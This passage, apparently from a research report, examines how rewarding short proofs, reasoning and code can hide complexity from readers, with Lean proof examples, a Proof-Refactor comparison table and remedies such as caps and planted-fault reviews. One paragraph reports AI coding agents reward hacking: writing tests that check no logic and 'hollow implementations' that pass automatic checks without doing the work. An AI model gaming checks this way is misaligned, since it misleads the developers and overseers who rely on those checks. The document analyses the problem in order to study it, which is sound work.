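Some of the removed text probably helped nobody. One theorem says that if x is a negative whole number and 24x leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1,199, then x is at most −449. The original proof tests every value from −448 to −1, and the shortened proof is the single word `omega`. A person could instead multiply by 50. Since 24 × 50 is 1,200, which leaves a remainder of 1, x must leave the same remainder as 15 × 50 = 750. The largest negative number that does so is 750 − 1,199 = −449. This argument shows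 where −449 comes from, which neither the long original proof nor the one-word proof does.

In another case, shortening probably does help. A proof that a certain sequence equals n! + 2ⁿ shrank from 320 tokens (roughly, words and symbols) to 34. The short version is easy to recognise as a proof by induction, with three starting cases and a general step. The algebra is now hidden inside a tactic, but most mathematicians would be happy not to see it.

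Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, avoid rewarding length. Their system finds reusable fragments in a proof, turns them into general lemmas, proves those and rebuilds the original proof around them. They compared it with another refactoring tool, using a language model to score the results for readability and other qualities:

| Proofs | Tool | Words removed | Readability score |
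|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025 (12 problems) | Comparison tool | 8.3% | 3.99 |
| Putnam 2025 (12 problems) | Proof-Refactor | 4.5% | 4.26 |
| PutnamBench (96 problems) | Comparison tool | 4.0% | 3.67 |
| PutnamBench (96 problems) | Proof-Refactor | 6.5% | 4.18 |

The versions that scored as more readable were longer on one set of problems and shorter on the other, so length would have been a poor guide to the scores. However, the scores are only a proxy for how readable people find each version. In a human review of 28 problems, the model and the reviewers agreed on the better version 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scoring instructions also reward well-designed lemmas, which Proof-Refactor aims to produce, so some of its advantage may come from those instructions.

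Developers have become more explicit about this gap. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on three scores: length, the number of separate subproofs and the number of library results a proof mentions by name. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues say reviewers have not validated any of these scores. They also point out that the count of names misses everything that tactics such as `omega` use internally, so a proof can look self-contained while depending on many other results.

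### Reasoning text and code

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes reward them for keeping it brief, mainly to save time and computing. Shortening the text may remove only repetition, or it may remove steps that a reader needs. For example, "47 × 23 = 1,081" is shorter than "47 × 20 = 940, 47 × 3 = 141, and 940 + 141 = 1,081". If the model gets the product wrong, a reader can find the mistake in the longer version. In the shorter one, the calculation happens inside the model, where a reader can't see it. The word count falls whether padding or useful steps are removed, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. To test whether brevity makes errors harder to find, researchers would have to give readers long and short versions of faulty reasoning and count how many errors they find in each.

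Code is easier to examine because its scores are simple to calculate. The function that looked for the first repeated number in a list had a cognitive complexity of 6. Moving the inner loop into a function of its own gives this:

```
function firstRepeat(list)
    for i from 1 to length(list)
        if appearsBefore(list, i)
            return list[i]
    return nothing

function appearsBefore(list, i)
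    for j from 1 to i - 1
        if list[i] = list[j]
            return true
    return false
```

Each function now scores 3, because each has one loop and one nested "if". Most programmers would probably find this version clearer, since the name `appearsBefore` describes the inner loop's purpose. If the new function were called `helper2`, both scores would still be 3, but the reader would have to look at its code to find out what it does. The name doesn't affect whether a tool flags the functions for exceeding a limit, so an optimiser rewarded only for getting below that limit would get no extra reward for choosing the helpful name.

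*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes similar failures in AI coding agents. An agent under strong pressure for speed can produce code that is fast but impossible to maintain. A target for test coverage can lead to tests that run every line without checking the logic. The paper also counts 2,243 recorded runs of what it calls hollow implementation, where the output passes the automatic check without doing the intended work. These runs show how readily agents exploit a measure, but not how often they would make code less readable to shorten it, because the agents were trying to pass a check rather than lower a complexity score.

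### Remedies and their costs

Counting bits, including those in the constants, is the most direct remedy for Boué's trick. It takes little computation, but someone has to decide how precisely each constant needs to be stated. It works less well for library calls. A call to `omega` adds almost nothing to the count if the library is left out, but counting the certificate behind each call penalises a proof for details that no reader needs to see. Any such count also depends on the choice of language.

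Developers can also replace a steady penalty with a cap. With a cap of 15 nodes, the optimiser gains nothing by cutting a formula from 12 nodes to 8, which weakens the incentive to save nodes in strange ways. But someone has to choose the cap, and one set too low can exclude the best design. A cap also doesn't address complexity that the score misses. Boué's formula, for example, is four nodes under this cap. Nor would a cap bring gravity back into the short pendulum formula, which already fits its data without it.

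Using several scores at once makes complexity harder to displace, because complexity that one score misses may show up in another. Gu and colleagues tried a related change, replacing length with a measure of the work Lean does to check a proof. On the easier problems, this eliminated the short but slow proofs, and the average reduction in length fell only from 88% to 81%. On the harder problems, it fell from 57% to 49%.

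More scores also mean more compromises. *Lean Refactor* reports that proof length, checking cost and compatibility with different Lean versions often conflict. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes an AI agent that works on 60 tasks of this kind. With each added score, it becomes rarer for one design to beat another on every score, so the reviewer has more candidates to choose between. If none of the scores measures how easily people understand a design, an optimiser can do well on all of them and still produce something unreadable.

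Another approach is to make the generator build from parts that the reader already knows. This would favour the one-line library call in ProofJudge over a proof from scratch, and a circuit with a recognisable adder over an unfamiliar arrangement of gates. But it also discourages good new ideas. *Studying proof data with proof theory* shows how this can happen with a score based on Mathlib. Any proof that departs from Mathlib's usual style gets a worse score, even if the proof is just as good. Readers also differ in which parts they know, and libraries change.

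These remedies all adjust the score, and only a test with readers can show whether the adjustment worked. It must use designs that the optimiser produced under the new score, since results for older designs may not carry over. For reviewers, the most relevant task is finding planted faults. A researcher could take pairs of equally accurate designs, one short and one longer, and introduce faults such as a reversed sign, a missing variable or a formula that is undefined for some inputs. Experts would review a mixture of faulty and sound designs without knowing how many faults there were. The researcher would record the faults they found, their false alarms and the time they took.

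Testing how well reviewers find faults in designs takes a lot of expert time. If reviewers found 60% of the faults in one kind of design and 80% in the other, a standard statistical test would need about 80 independent judgments of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Smaller differences would need many more. Developers also can't keep reusing the same set of faults, because a generator tuned to pass the test may improve only on those faults.

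Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, especially if they are visible on the page, like a reversed sign. A fair test would therefore need many omissions among its planted faults, and reviewers who know the subject well enough to have a chance of spotting them.
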